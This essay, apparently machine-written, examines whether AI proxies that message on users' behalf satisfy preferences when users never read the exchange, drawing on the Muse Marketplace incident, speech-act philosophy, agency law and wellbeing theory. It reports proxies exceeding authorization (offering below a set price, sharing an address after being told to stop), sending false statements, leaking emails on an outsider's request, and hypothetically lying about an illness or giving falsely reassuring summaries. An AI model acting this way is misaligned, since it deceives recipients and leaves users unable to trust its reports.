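# Whether AI proxies that speak for people satisfy preferences or improve wellbeing when users cannot see what was said

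## AI proxies and what their users get to see

An AI proxy is an AI system that writes and sends messages in a person's name without that person approving each one. The user is the person it writes for, and the recipient is whoever receives the messages, directly or through their own proxy. People can now have proxies handle small everyday negotiations, such as selling a keyboard or booking a table, and may never read the conversation. Instead, they see the result or a summary of the record, which is the complete text of what the proxy said and was told.

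It is not obvious how anyone would know whether AI proxies get people what they want and make their lives better, as the companies that offer them say. A user who hasn't read a conversation might have no good reason to say it went as they would have wished, even if it did.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse, an agent Meta had launched earlier that month, manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. Muse accepted $10 from a buyer, Usman, for a used Logitech keyboard listed at CA$15, and sent him the address of Robb's building. Usman arrived at about 9:15 in the evening with his wife and daughter, according to Markus Brinsa's blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 a reply came from Robb's account: "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know there was a buyer. Usman gave up at 9:38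 and left a negative rating.

Robb learned all this from Muse late that night. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes the screenshots he posted. Muse gave him the times, mentioned the bad rating, and acknowledged that the 9:27 reply had made the missed pickup worse. It also told him that it had already sent Usman an apology from his account. The update was frank, but Robb received it only after everything it described had happened.

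Robb seems to have given Muse permission to share his address without understanding that he had. He had typed in the address himself as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options, and had asked for buyer conversations that were "short, casual, and human". When Muse requested permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time", which he took to mean that Muse could answer messages without asking him every time. *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that he later went through the records with Meta's staff and found that he had allowed automatic replies based on a template that included the address. Meta said its review had found no breach of its privacy rules, and it has a case where the address is concerned.

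Robb expected Muse to check with him before it agreed to a sale, and permission to answer buyers does not obviously include permission to close a deal. He had explicitly set a minimum price for a second item, but Muse seemingly suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*. Meta acknowledged that error. "Yep, I'm here!" would have been false whatever permissions Robb had granted. NDTV Profit points out that neither the screenshots nor Robb's account establishes why Muse did any of this.

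### From suggested wording to proxies that talk to each other

Muse is an example of AI-mediated communication. The usual definition comes from Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020): communication between people in which an intelligent agent changes, adds to or generates messages on a communicator's behalf to achieve some goal of the communicator's. This covers many cases, so it helps to sort them by what the user sees before a message goes out.

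The most limited AI proxies only suggest wording. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* introduces its subject with Gmail, which has long offered users whole sentences. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) recounts an earlier experiment in which suggested replies changed how people wrote and made them trust the other person more, perhaps because the suggestions used warmer language. The user can still see every word and delete any of them.

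Another kind of proxy drafts a message and waits for the user to approve it. Muse does this by default for email. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse will check with the user before sending an email or buying anything. Muse is now available in the United States, free for most purposes, with paid plans for heavier use.

Since March 2026, Meta's AI has been able to write a stock answer for Facebook Marketplace sellers whose buyers ask whether an item is still for sale, according to PCMag's *Is This Still Available?*. The seller edits the answer once, and it then goes to everyone who asks. Ammon News' *Facebook Marketplace’s new AI ends the “is this available” nightmare* reports that these replies can draw on the listing's price, description and pickup location. The seller approves the wording but not each occasion on which it is sent. That rarely matters for "it's still available",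 but it matters a great deal for "I'm here", which can be true one minute and false the next. The reply Usman got at 9:27 was automatic.

Further along the scale, the system sends messages that nobody has approved, and the term "AI proxy" begins to apply. Muse is again an example, once a user has pressed "Allow Always". Even without that permission, it completes some tasks it treats as low-risk without sign-off, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. A single click therefore moves the same product from one place on the scale to another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which sorts agents into five levels by the user's role, argues that autonomy is a design choice and need not follow from an agent's capability.

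In the most extreme case, two proxies talk to each other. In 2024, Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating company Bumble, suggested that a user's "dating concierge" might one day go on dates with other people's concierges and report back with three names. Pringle (2024), in *Bumble’s Whitney Wolfe Herd says your dating ‘AI concierge’ will soon date*, presents this as an idea rather than a product announcement. The AI matchmakers on sale by May 2026 are similar, but they don't give each user a separate proxy. With one of them, Known, users pay $15 to secure a date and talk to the matchmaker but never chat with each other in the app, according to Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman*. The same matchmaker acts as a go-between for both sides.

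*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which each participant's agent joined a group discussion with two other agents, "Mary" and "Sam", who gave work updates, looked for a meeting time and objected to the price of a holiday rental. Mary and Sam played people but did not represent real users, so only one side of the conversation had a real user behind it. Products already on sale could accidentally put real users' proxies on both sides. If a buyer and a seller on Marketplace both left their messages to Muse, two proxies would be negotiating, possibly without either user knowing.

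### Why a user may be unable to check

Approval happens before an AI proxy sends a message. Inspection means reading the record, or enough of it to check what was said, and can happen afterwards. A user who approved nothing may therefore still be able to read everything, although several things can prevent inspection.

Sometimes there is no record to read, or someone else keeps it. A telephone call leaves no text unless the system transcribes it. If a matchmaker like Known's describes one client to another, the first client will see the description only if the company chooses to show it. Some of what shapes a proxy's messages is also hidden from users. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code of twelve open-source agents and components and found operations that users may never see. These include unexplained background changes to what an agent has stored, and "forget"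 requests that archive the material instead of erasing it. The researchers did not run the systems, so their findings show how the developers set them up, not how often these operations happen.

In other cases, a full record exists but is too long for the user to keep up with. Wolfe Herd's imagined concierge would spare its user from talking to 600 people. If each conversation ran to 500 words, the record would be 300,000 words long and take about twenty hours to read, which someone using a concierge to save time is unlikely to do. Even when the exchange is short, the user can receive the record too late to change what was said. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent Borges built for himself, which once telephoned a restaurant to book him a table. The hostess misheard the name, Liv corrected her, and the call ended within three minutes. The restaurant's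 text message confirming the table arrived before Borges had finished reading the transcript.

Meta promises a "complete audit trail" of what Muse has done and plans to do. The trail may well be complete, but a user can't confirm that by reading it, because an omitted message leaves no visible gap. An employee who tested Muse around the time of its launch complained that it "silently ignored other errors" while it was supposed to be watching for tickets, according to internal posts that Reuters saw and The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails* relayed. The complaint doesn't show that the audit trail has holes, but it does show a kind of failure that a user would not learn about from the agent. To check the trail, a user would need a second copy of the record from another source, especially since an agent's own report of its work can be false. The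 buyer in a Marketplace sale has such a copy, but often nobody has one after a phone call.

Robb's case doesn't fit any of these very well. The messages went out from his own account, the exchange was short, and Usman had the other copy. Robb could have read the exchange at any time, but he had no reason to think it existed.

Some users know there is something to read and choose not to read it. Feng and colleagues interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nearly all of whom regarded the agent as a romantic partner. One of them, P10, set up an email channel for her agent partly so that she would not have to read its letters. Several participants similarly refrained from looking, out of respect for the agent. Unlike a user whose provider withholds the record, P10 knows the letters exist and can read them at any time. Not reading them may also be exactly what she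 wants, in which case leaving them closed gives her something she values.

However, because she declined to read the letters, she knows as little about their contents as she would if the company had deleted them, and the letters still went to real people. Another participant, P9, rarely interfered with what her agent wrote in its diaries. But when it mentioned her occupation in a forum post, she was able to have the post revised because she had found out about it.

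### Two claims, and who could back them up

*Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone will have an agent that will "improve your relationships, health, career" and much else. Meta's launch post makes more practical promises, such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Those are promises to get people what they want, whereas the essay promises to make their lives go better.

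Preference satisfaction means that things are as the person wants them. Some preferences are about results, such as the price of a keyboard (outcome preferences). Others are about what the proxy says in the person's name and how it says it, regardless of the result (process preferences).

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. A conversation improves it if the person's life goes better than it would have without the conversation.

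Someone might claim that a proxy's conversation satisfied the user's preferences, or that it improved the wellbeing of the user or the recipient. For each claim, we can ask whether it is true and whether anyone is in a position to assert it. People easily confuse these two questions because, in ordinary life, the person who did the talking can usually answer both.

Muse's conversations had not satisfied Robb's preferences, but at seven o'clock that evening, before anyone had come to the door, he could not have known. If Muse had turned down every offer under $15, not shared the address and told nobody that he was at home, it would have satisfied them, and Robb would still have had only a permission prompt and a company's assurances as evidence. Had a friend asked how the sale was going, he could have given the same answer in either case, "fine, Muse is handling it", without knowing whether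 it was true.

To say whether a conversation satisfied someone's preferences, you need to know both what was said and what the person wanted, and that evening no one knew both. Usman knew what was said but not what Robb wanted, and he believed he was talking to Robb. He could not have refused to deal with software either, since, as *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) observes of online dating, people cannot decline what they cannot detect. Meta could access the records, but Robb's settings did not include his expectation that Muse would ask him before it accepted an offer. Robb and Meta's staff had to go through the records together afterwards to work out even what he had allowed.

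The wellbeing claim requires still more evidence, because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and a record shows only what happened. Usman lost an evening over a ten-dollar keyboard, then made up with Robb and came back to buy something else from him. Even a complete record of their messages would not settle whether either man was better off for Muse's involvement.

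Users can also get evidence about a proxy by testing it. After the keyboard sale, Robb told Muse to stop giving out his address, then had friends message the listing to test whether it would obey. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that, by Robb's account, Muse gave out the address again. One leak was enough to show that the instruction didn't work. If his friends had not received the address, he would have learned much less, because a few test messages are weak evidence of how Muse will answer the next stranger who makes an offer.

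## When a proxy's words count as the user's own

Suppose Ana is selling a bicycle and asks a friend to deal with a buyer. How far the friend's words count as Ana's depends largely on how much of the message the friend chooses.

A friend who acts as Ana's messenger in selling her bicycle only repeats what Ana told her. An interpreter chooses the words, because the buyer speaks another language, but the claims and offers are all Ana's. A spokesperson knows what Ana thinks of the bicycle and answers the buyer's questions in her own way, deciding which points to make. A negotiator also settles part of Ana's position. Ana may have told her only that she wants at least $200, so the friend decides whether to ask for $250 and when to accept less.

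An AI proxy can take on all of these roles within a few messages. It can pass on a pickup time, translate a question, describe the brakes and accept an offer. Usually nothing in the conversation shows when its role changes.

### Who writes the words and who stands behind them

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the utterance, as a loudspeaker does. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, whose beliefs they express, and who is committed to their content. A clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. A politician who delivers a speech someone else wrote is its animator and principal, but not its author.

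When Gmail suggests a sentence and the user sends it, the user is still the animator and has at least approved the wording. An AI proxy becomes the animator and does most of the author's work, while the user remains the principal. Ana may have supplied some of the sentiments, for instance by telling the proxy that she loves the bicycle, but she did not choose the words or when to say them.

The buyer may not see this division. Goffman observed that when we call someone a speaker, we usually imply that animator, author and principal are the same person. A buyer who gets a message from Ana's account will assume that Ana wrote it and so knows what it says. By contrast, everyone can see that a press secretary is stating someone else's position.

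The pronoun "I" makes this worse. Ludwig points out in *Proxy Assertion* that if Barack Obama's spokesman had said "neither I nor any White House official under me" had ordered surveillance, listeners would have taken "I" to mean the spokesman. A human spokesperson therefore has to refer to the principal by name. When an AI proxy writes "I", the recipient takes it to mean the user, which makes the proxy more like a ghostwriter, except that a ghostwriter's client normally reads the text before it goes out.

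Goffman's concept of the principal also combines several things that don't always occur together. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) describes the principal simply as the party socially responsible for what is said. Someone can be responsible for words that don't express her beliefs, and this is quite likely when she has never read them.

### How one person can assert something through another

In *Proxy Agency* (2017), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains in detail how a person's words can count as someone else's. He starts from the general case, in which an action by one person or group counts, under the right conditions, as another's. For example, when a company's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the company files for bankruptcy.

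This works, Ludwig argues, because people collectively accept that certain things have certain functions. A piece of wood is a rook only because both players treat it as one, and a $20 bill is money only because a community treats it as money. He calls these status functions. Those held by people who must use their own judgment to carry them out, such as judges and notaries, he calls status roles. Being a spokesperson is a status role. When a spokesperson speaks in that role, her words have the function of committing the principal as if he had said them himself.

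For a spokesperson's words to count as her principal's own, he must have authorized her to speak for him, and the audience must understand how spokespeople work and know that she is his. If both conditions hold, the principal asserts something through her, and she asserts it on his behalf without asserting anything in her own voice. Ludwig gives the example of a spokesman for Richard Nixon who denied that a particular decision had ever come before the president. If the denial was false and Nixon knew it, Nixon was the one who lied, whatever the spokesman privately believed.

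Ludwig says the principal may be asleep, unconscious or even dead when the spokesperson speaks, because he did his part earlier, when he appointed her and told her what to convey. This seems to support counting an AI proxy's unread messages as the user's own assertions, although in the simplest case the principal knows exactly what the spokesperson will say, because he supplied the statement.

When the spokesperson chooses her own words, Ludwig credits the principal only with the gist, meaning what he intended to convey or what follows straightforwardly from it. In a 2015 interview, the State Department spokeswoman Marie Harf said of the plan for defeating the Islamic State, "I think there's a few stages here." Ludwig thinks it fair to report that the Obama administration claimed to have a plan in several stages, but wrong to report that it claimed Harf thought so. The principal can disavow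 any detail finer than he intended and anything beyond the spokesperson's instructions.

So Ludwig's account requires Ana to have had something in mind that the words express, though she need not know the words themselves. If she listed the bicycle this morning and the proxy tells a buyer that it is for sale, she has asserted that through the proxy, even if she never sees the message. If the proxy adds that the bicycle is ideal for commuting, and Ana has no view on this, she has not asserted it. The reply telling Muse's buyer that Robb was at home was not Robb's assertion either, because it did not follow from any instruction Robb had given.

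A price is an awkward case for this rule. If Ana asked for at least $200 and the proxy agrees to $210, she never specifically intended that figure, so she should be able to disavow it. But a negotiator would be useless if the principal could always disavow the agreed price. Ludwig notes in a footnote that a principal can give someone the power to commit him to things he did not intend, as a general power of attorney does. A negotiator needs that kind of power, but a spokesperson doesn't. A user who tells a proxy to "handle the messages" may in effect give it this power while thinking she has only appointed a spokesperson.

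The second condition is a bigger obstacle. If the buyer doesn't know that he is dealing with a proxy, he isn't party to the arrangement, so by Ludwig's standard the message isn't a proxy assertion. It only appears to be Ana's own assertion. Telling the buyer that an AI is answering for her would remove this obstacle, but it would also make him wonder which of its statements she would stand behind.

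### Whether a machine can play the part

Many philosophers doubt that machines can assert anything. Löhr collects several versions of this doubt in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker argue that ChatGPT cannot take responsibility for the truth of what it says. Butlin and Viebahn argue that an asserter must have something to lose, and that losing credibility is not bad for a system with no interests.

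These doubts don't automatically rule out asserting things through a machine, because on Ludwig's account a human spokesperson doesn't assert anything in her own voice either. But she must be able to use words with an intended meaning, in a role she knows she occupies, while believing that this is what her principal wants to say. Whether an AI system does this is disputed, and if it doesn't, it can't hold a status role in Ludwig's sense.

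A proxy's messages might still have a status function, as banknotes do. A community could agree to treat whatever a person's proxy sends as committing that person, without settling what the proxy believes or intends. But people can know in advance what they are accepting with a banknote, because it always does the same thing. Since a proxy can write anything, the community would have to decide whether the user is committed to all of it and, if not, what the limits are.

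Löhr thinks that treating chatbots as proxies fails for a different reason. He imagines a future version of Alexa that keeps learning from its owner. He argues that if it wrongly tells her the sun is shining, she can't reasonably demand an apology from Amazon, whose engineers could neither predict nor control the remark. Yet a speaker who asserts something owes an account of it to the particular person who heard it. Nobody seems to owe one here, which Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. We must either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really speak.

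Löhr's Alexa talks to its owner, whereas an AI proxy talks to someone else in its owner's name, so the user could also be responsible for what it says. Ana couldn't have predicted her proxy's wording any better than Amazon's engineers could have predicted Alexa's, so the reasoning that excuses them would excuse her too. That seems too generous, because she let an unpredictable system write to strangers as if it were her, and the strangers bore much of the risk. If she knew it was unpredictable, that counts against her.

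Sparrow and Flenady (2025) hold in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted. Suppose the proxy tells the buyer that the frame has no cracks. On their view, he has good reason to believe it only if Ana or somebody else has accepted responsibility for what the proxy says. He will assume Ana has, because he thinks she wrote it.

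### When the law holds a person to someone else's words

Courts have to decide such cases even though philosophers disagree about assertion. In the United States, they mostly rely on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), the standard summary of that law, distinguishes two ways an agent can have the power to bind a principal.

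An agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants her to act as she does. She has apparent authority if the other party reasonably believes that she may act for the principal and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did.

Suppose Ana tells the buyer, "My friend is handling the sale," and privately tells the friend to accept no less than $200. The friend accepts $180. The friend had no actual authority to do that, but probably had apparent authority, because the buyer could not have known about the limit. Ana would then have to sell at $180, and could seek the $20 difference from her friend.

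Neither idea fits an AI proxy neatly. Actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and it is unclear what that would mean for software. Apparent authority depends on what the buyer believes about an agent, and a buyer who thinks he is writing to Ana has no beliefs about any agent. The Restatement's commentary avoids the difficulty by saying that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and treating programs as instruments of the people who use them.

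The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, including Ohio, takes a similar approach. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. According to the official commentary, the necessary intent comes from the way people program and use the machine. Courts may also read the definition to account for future programs that learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, according to the same commentary.

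Under Section 14, Ana can't escape a sale merely because she never read the messages. But the section provides only that a contract *may* be formed this way, and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. Section 14 doesn't make every message from a proxy an offer, and it doesn't address what happens when a proxy ignores its user's limit. If the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake, a court might well hold Ana to $180, as it would if her friend had agreed to that price.

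### Several masters, or the user's own powers

In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that comparing AI agents to human agents is misleading. Agency law assumes that one person agrees to act for another, at her request and under her control. But an AI agent's behavior depends on the company that trained the model, the company that runs it, the developer who built the product, and the user, who can't see or change most of what the others have done. Under agency law, agents also owe duties to the person they act for, including loyalty and keeping her informed. The law enforces these duties by making agents pay when they break them, but software has no money or reputation to lose.

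They cite evidence that the parties a proxy answers to can have conflicting interests. In one test, most of 23 language models followed instructions, hidden from the user, to recommend sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. In another, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than their owner described the request as urgent.

An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren't Agents*, considers who the legal agent could be instead. The AI system can't be the agent because it isn't a legal person and can't make agreements or own property. It can't be a subagent of the provider either, since a subagent must be personally liable to the principal. That leaves the provider, which would have to take full responsibility for what its system does. Providers often use their terms of service to avoid this responsibility, such as by capping their liability.

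Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that a user who sends an AI agent to a website is exercising her own powers through the agent, just as she does through a browser. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient, because blocking that person blocks the patient's own authority. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, similarly describe the agent's authority as derived from the user's. They add that the user must be able to revoke this authority and that it can't exceed what the user was already entitled to do.

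Both papers are mainly about whether platforms may shut AI agents out, and their argument is stronger on that question than on speech. A browser opens the page Ana asks for but doesn't decide what she tells a buyer. Someone who makes medical decisions for a patient does decide, but is a person others can question and remove. Pattison and colleagues also accept that an agent violates the relationship when it goes beyond what its user authorized, and a user who can't see the record may not find out that it has.

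The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ana can use her own power to sell a bicycle through a proxy that also serves other parties, and she can be bound by a tool that isn't a legal person. The poor fit between AI proxies and agency law matters more for the protection she gets in return. If her friend sells the bicycle too cheaply, Ana can recover the loss from the friend. If her AI proxy does, she still has to honor the sale, and the provider's terms may leave her with nobody to recover the loss from. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that a major purpose of agency law is to protect the people on the other side of the deal. Treating an AI proxy as its user's instrument keeps most of that protection but removes much of the user's own.

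### Being bound, being answerable and meaning it

Words bind a person when they change what she owes others, whether she likes it or not. She is answerable for them when the recipient can fairly ask her to explain or correct them, or to make amends. She means them when they express a belief, intention or feeling she has and she presents it as her own, either directly or by telling someone else to convey it. All three are usually true of messages Ana writes herself, but when a proxy writes them, some can easily be true without the others.

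If the proxy offers Ana's bicycle for $210, she is bound by the offer, and she meant at least the gist of it, which was to sell for $200 or more. If the proxy offers it for $180, she may still be bound, but to a price she had specifically decided against. She is answerable to the buyer in both cases, because he relied on an offer that came from her account.

Now suppose the bicycle has been in a crash, which Ana knows but never mentioned to the proxy. When the buyer asks whether it has ever been in one, the proxy says no. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, a seller's factual claim about the goods can become a warranty even if she never intended to give one. Ana could therefore owe the buyer compensation, but she hasn't lied to him, because she didn't intend the proxy to deny the crash. Nixon, by contrast, would have lied through his spokesman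 because he meant the denial to go out.

Whether Ana is answerable for the claim depends on what asserting something commits a person to. *Commitment Accounts of Assertion* (Shapiro, 2018) compares two views. The first, associated with C. S. Peirce, holds that the speaker becomes liable if the claim turns out to be false. The second, associated with Robert Brandom and which Shapiro considers easier to defend, holds that the speaker must give reasons for the claim or withdraw it when others challenge her. Ana can be liable without knowing about the message, but she can't defend or withdraw the claim, as the second view requires, until she reads the record or the buyer complains.

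Ana may not be the only one responsible. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) examines how to assign responsibility to principals and proxies for what each contributes to an act. Ana contributed by letting the proxy describe a bicycle without telling it the bicycle's history. A human proxy who invented an answer would be responsible for inventing it. An AI proxy can't bear that responsibility, so it falls to the provider, if it falls to anyone.

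The difference between meaning words and being bound by them is clearest in an apology. Suppose Ana forgets to meet the buyer, and her proxy writes, "So sorry, this was completely my fault. I'll take $20 off." She may be bound by the discount, but a message she hasn't seen can't make her sorry. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot Apologies*, argue that when chatbots apologize for themselves, they lack the moral agency that would make the apology matter. Ana has that agency but didn't exercise it in the apology her proxy sent.

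Ana wouldn't have to read every apology to mean it. If she had told the proxy, "Please tell him I'm sorry," she would have apologized through it, whatever words it chose. If she felt sorry but had told the proxy nothing, the message would describe her feelings correctly, but she still wouldn't have apologized. She could approve the discount afterwards and become bound by it, which lawyers call ratification, but that wouldn't mean she was sorry when the buyer read the apology. The buyer receives the same message in every case and can't tell from it whether Ana is sorry.

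## Whether words the user never sees can satisfy a preference

Ana never saw the apology her AI proxy sent, but it may still have given her something she wanted. If she wanted the buyer to receive an apology for the missed meeting, her preference was satisfied, but if she wanted to apologize to him herself, it wasn't. The difference depends on what she wanted and whether it happened, since she didn't see the message in either case.

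Most philosophers who write about desire understand a person's preference to be satisfied if and only if what she wants to be true is true. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, starts from this condition and points out that it doesn't require any feeling of satisfaction. In the same sense, a candidate can satisfy the requirements for a job before anyone opens her application.

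Words the user never sees can therefore satisfy a preference. Suppose Ana wants her proxy to be courteous to buyers. When it is courteous to one of them, what she wanted has happened, whether or not she reads the exchange. Rudeness would frustrate the same preference, even if she never found out.

The condition also needs to specify when the person has the preference, which matters more when a proxy acts out of sight. Heathwood imagines that all his life he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before it he changes his mind and wants easy listening. Playing rock and roll would match what he had wanted for decades, but it would be an odd way to give him what he wants. He considers requiring that a person want something at the same time as they get it. Suppose Ana wanted to sell the bicycle this morning but has decided by evening to keep it. If the proxy sells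 it at nine o'clock for $210, the sale matches a preference she no longer has.

### The stranger who recovers

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines a case that seems to count against this view. He meets a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal, feels sympathy, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If fulfilling any of a person's desires makes his life go better, then the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

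However, Parfit doesn't deny that his desire was fulfilled. He wanted the stranger to recover, and the stranger did. He rejects the further claim that this was good for him. The case is therefore an objection to a theory of wellbeing, not to the satisfaction condition.

A proxy's words are also less remote from the user than the stranger's recovery is from Parfit. One remedy he discusses is to count only desires about one's own life. He gives the example of an exiled parent who can't get news of his children. An avalanche that kills one of them frustrates his desire for the child's life to go well, which isn't a desire about his own life. But if the children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, that frustrates his desire to be a successful parent, which is about his own life. Ana's wish that her proxy be courteous is more like the desire to be a successful parent,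 because she put the proxy to work and the buyer takes its words to be hers. A mere hope that the buyer would enjoy the bicycle for years would be more like the wish about the stranger.

Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* gives a case even closer to a proxy. An author living under a repressive regime gives his manuscript to a confidant, who smuggles it out and publishes it abroad. Readers receive it very well, but the news never reaches the author. Forrester thinks the author is no better off, even though the desire was about his own life. But he describes the author as having wanted something that came about without his knowledge. People can disagree about whether the author benefited while agreeing that the confidant did what the author wanted.

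### Whether the user has to know

Some philosophers think that what happens outside a person's awareness can't make her life better. They usually argue that she must know about or experience the satisfaction of a desire to benefit from it. Someone might instead argue that the desire isn't satisfied at all without that knowledge or experience, in which case the summary a proxy gives its user would matter a great deal.

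One possible condition is that only what enters a person's experience counts. Parfit describes a theory like this, Preference-Hedonism, which considers only preferences about features of one's life that one can detect by introspection. If someone wants not to be deceived, all that matters on this theory is that they believe they aren't being deceived. James Griffin gives a reason to resist such a condition in *Well-Being* (1986), in a passage Heathwood quotes. Someone cheated out of an inheritance they never expected may be worse off without knowing it. A proxy could easily cause a similar loss. Suppose a recruiter writes to Ana about a job she would love, and her proxy replies that she isn't interested. Her day goes on as before, but she has lost an opportunity she would have wanted.

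Griffin was more worried that people have desires about things that don't affect their lives. He considered counting only desires that are among a person's central aims. That might exclude the desire for the stranger's recovery, but it would also exclude many of a proxy user's small preferences about wording.

Heathwood instead defends a theory on which a person's life goes well to the extent that she believes she is getting what she wants. In the official version, the belief doesn't have to be true. He also describes a version that requires the belief to be true, for readers who think deception makes a life worse, as it seems to for a businessman who wrongly thinks his family loves him.

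Forrester requires a person to be aware that her desire is satisfied, and by awareness he means conscious knowledge. He thinks a true belief isn't enough, because if it were, a person could improve her life by convincing herself that all her desires were satisfied and being right about some by luck. Suppose Ana's proxy ends every summary with "I was courteous throughout," whatever it wrote. If she believes this on a day when it happens to be true, she has a true belief but doesn't know that the proxy was courteous.

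The table below shows what would follow if each of these were a condition for satisfying Ana's preference for courtesy.

| Condition for satisfaction | Proxy is courteous, summary is true | Proxy is rude, summary is falsely reassuring | Proxy is courteous, no summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy is courteous | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| Ana believes it is courteous | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied only if she assumes it |
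| Ana believes it, and it is true | Satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied only if she assumes it |
| Ana is aware that it is courteous | Satisfied only if the summary gives her knowledge | Not satisfied | Not satisfied, unless she finds out another way |

A rude proxy hasn't done what Ana wanted, even if she is pleased with it. If belief were enough to satisfy a preference, a provider could satisfy every user's preference for courtesy by rewriting the summaries and leaving the messages as rude as before. It might not even need summaries, since many users will assume all is well. Heathwood can accept something like this as a theory of wellbeing, because he thinks a deceived life can still go well for the person living it. But he doesn't claim that such a person's desires are satisfied, and he says that on his theory something can be good for someone even though it satisfies none of her desires.

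A simpler explanation of why a success seems incomplete when the user never sees it is that people who want something often also want to know whether they got it. If Ana wants the proxy to be courteous and wants to know that it was, a courteous message she never hears about satisfies the first preference but not the second.

Forrester rejects this explanation as a theory of wellbeing. If every desire came with a desire to know that it was satisfied, that second desire would need a third, and so on forever. If only some desires did, the theory couldn't explain why a dog that wants its owner home gains nothing while the owner hides in the bathroom, since a dog has no concept of knowledge and so can't want to know. Neither objection affects the weaker claim that some users want to know what their proxies said. Others, like P10 with her AI companion's letters, would rather not know.

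Forrester also argues that anyone who denies the awareness requirement should gladly take a dollar to forget that all her desires are satisfied. Most people would presumably refuse. But they could refuse because they want to know whether their desires are satisfied, and forgetting would frustrate that desire.

### A lower rent and an invented illness

Ruth pays $1,800 a month in rent and asks her proxy to get it down to $1,650. The proxy tells her landlord that she is recovering from heart surgery and can't work full time, though she is healthy. The landlord agrees at once, and Ruth gets a one-line summary: "Your landlord has agreed to $1,650 a month from November 1."

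The summary is true, and she can confirm it from her bank statement. Her preference about the outcome is satisfied. Whether the conversation gave her what she wanted overall depends on whether she also cared what the proxy said in her name.

Suppose Ruth wanted a lower rent and didn't mind how the proxy got it. Then the conversation satisfied all her preferences about it, even though the proxy lied. The lie wronged the landlord, and Ruth's indifference to it may reflect badly on her, but neither means that her preferences went unsatisfied.

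Most people would have some process preferences here. The table lists several that Ruth might have alongside her preference for a lower rent.

| What Ruth might want | Is it satisfied? | Can she tell from the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| To pay $1,650 or less | Yes | Yes |
| That nobody lies in her name | No | No |
| That the landlord learns nothing true about her health | Yes | No |
| That her health doesn't come up at all | No | No |
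| That he lowers the rent because she is a good tenant | No | No |

Two of these five preferences are satisfied, but that doesn't tell us much, because she might care far more about some than about others. Parfit and Heathwood both describe theories that give each desire a number for its strength, then add the numbers for satisfied desires and subtract those for unsatisfied ones. Suppose Ruth has only the first two preferences, and her preference for lower rent has a strength of 6. With the same message and the same rent, the total is 6 − 4 = 2 if her preference for honesty has a strength of 4, but 6 − 9 = −3 if it has a strength of 9.

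Parfit doubts that adding up desires in this way tells us what is best for someone. He imagines injecting a person with a drug that makes her wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, which she can always have. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful. Each dose satisfies that desire, so the total keeps rising, but she would prefer never to have become addicted. Parfit finds it more plausible to ask what a person prefers about her life, or some part of it, as a whole. We could similarly ask whether Ruth would rather pay $1,650 with the lie or $1,800 without it. If she would rather pay $1,800, the conversation went against her overall preference, although it saves her $150 a month.

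She might instead have had a single preference, to get a lower rent by honest negotiation. In that case the proxy didn't satisfy her preference even partly. The instruction "get my rent down" fits this preference just as well as it fits not caring how the proxy does it, so the proxy can't tell from the instruction alone which is true of her.

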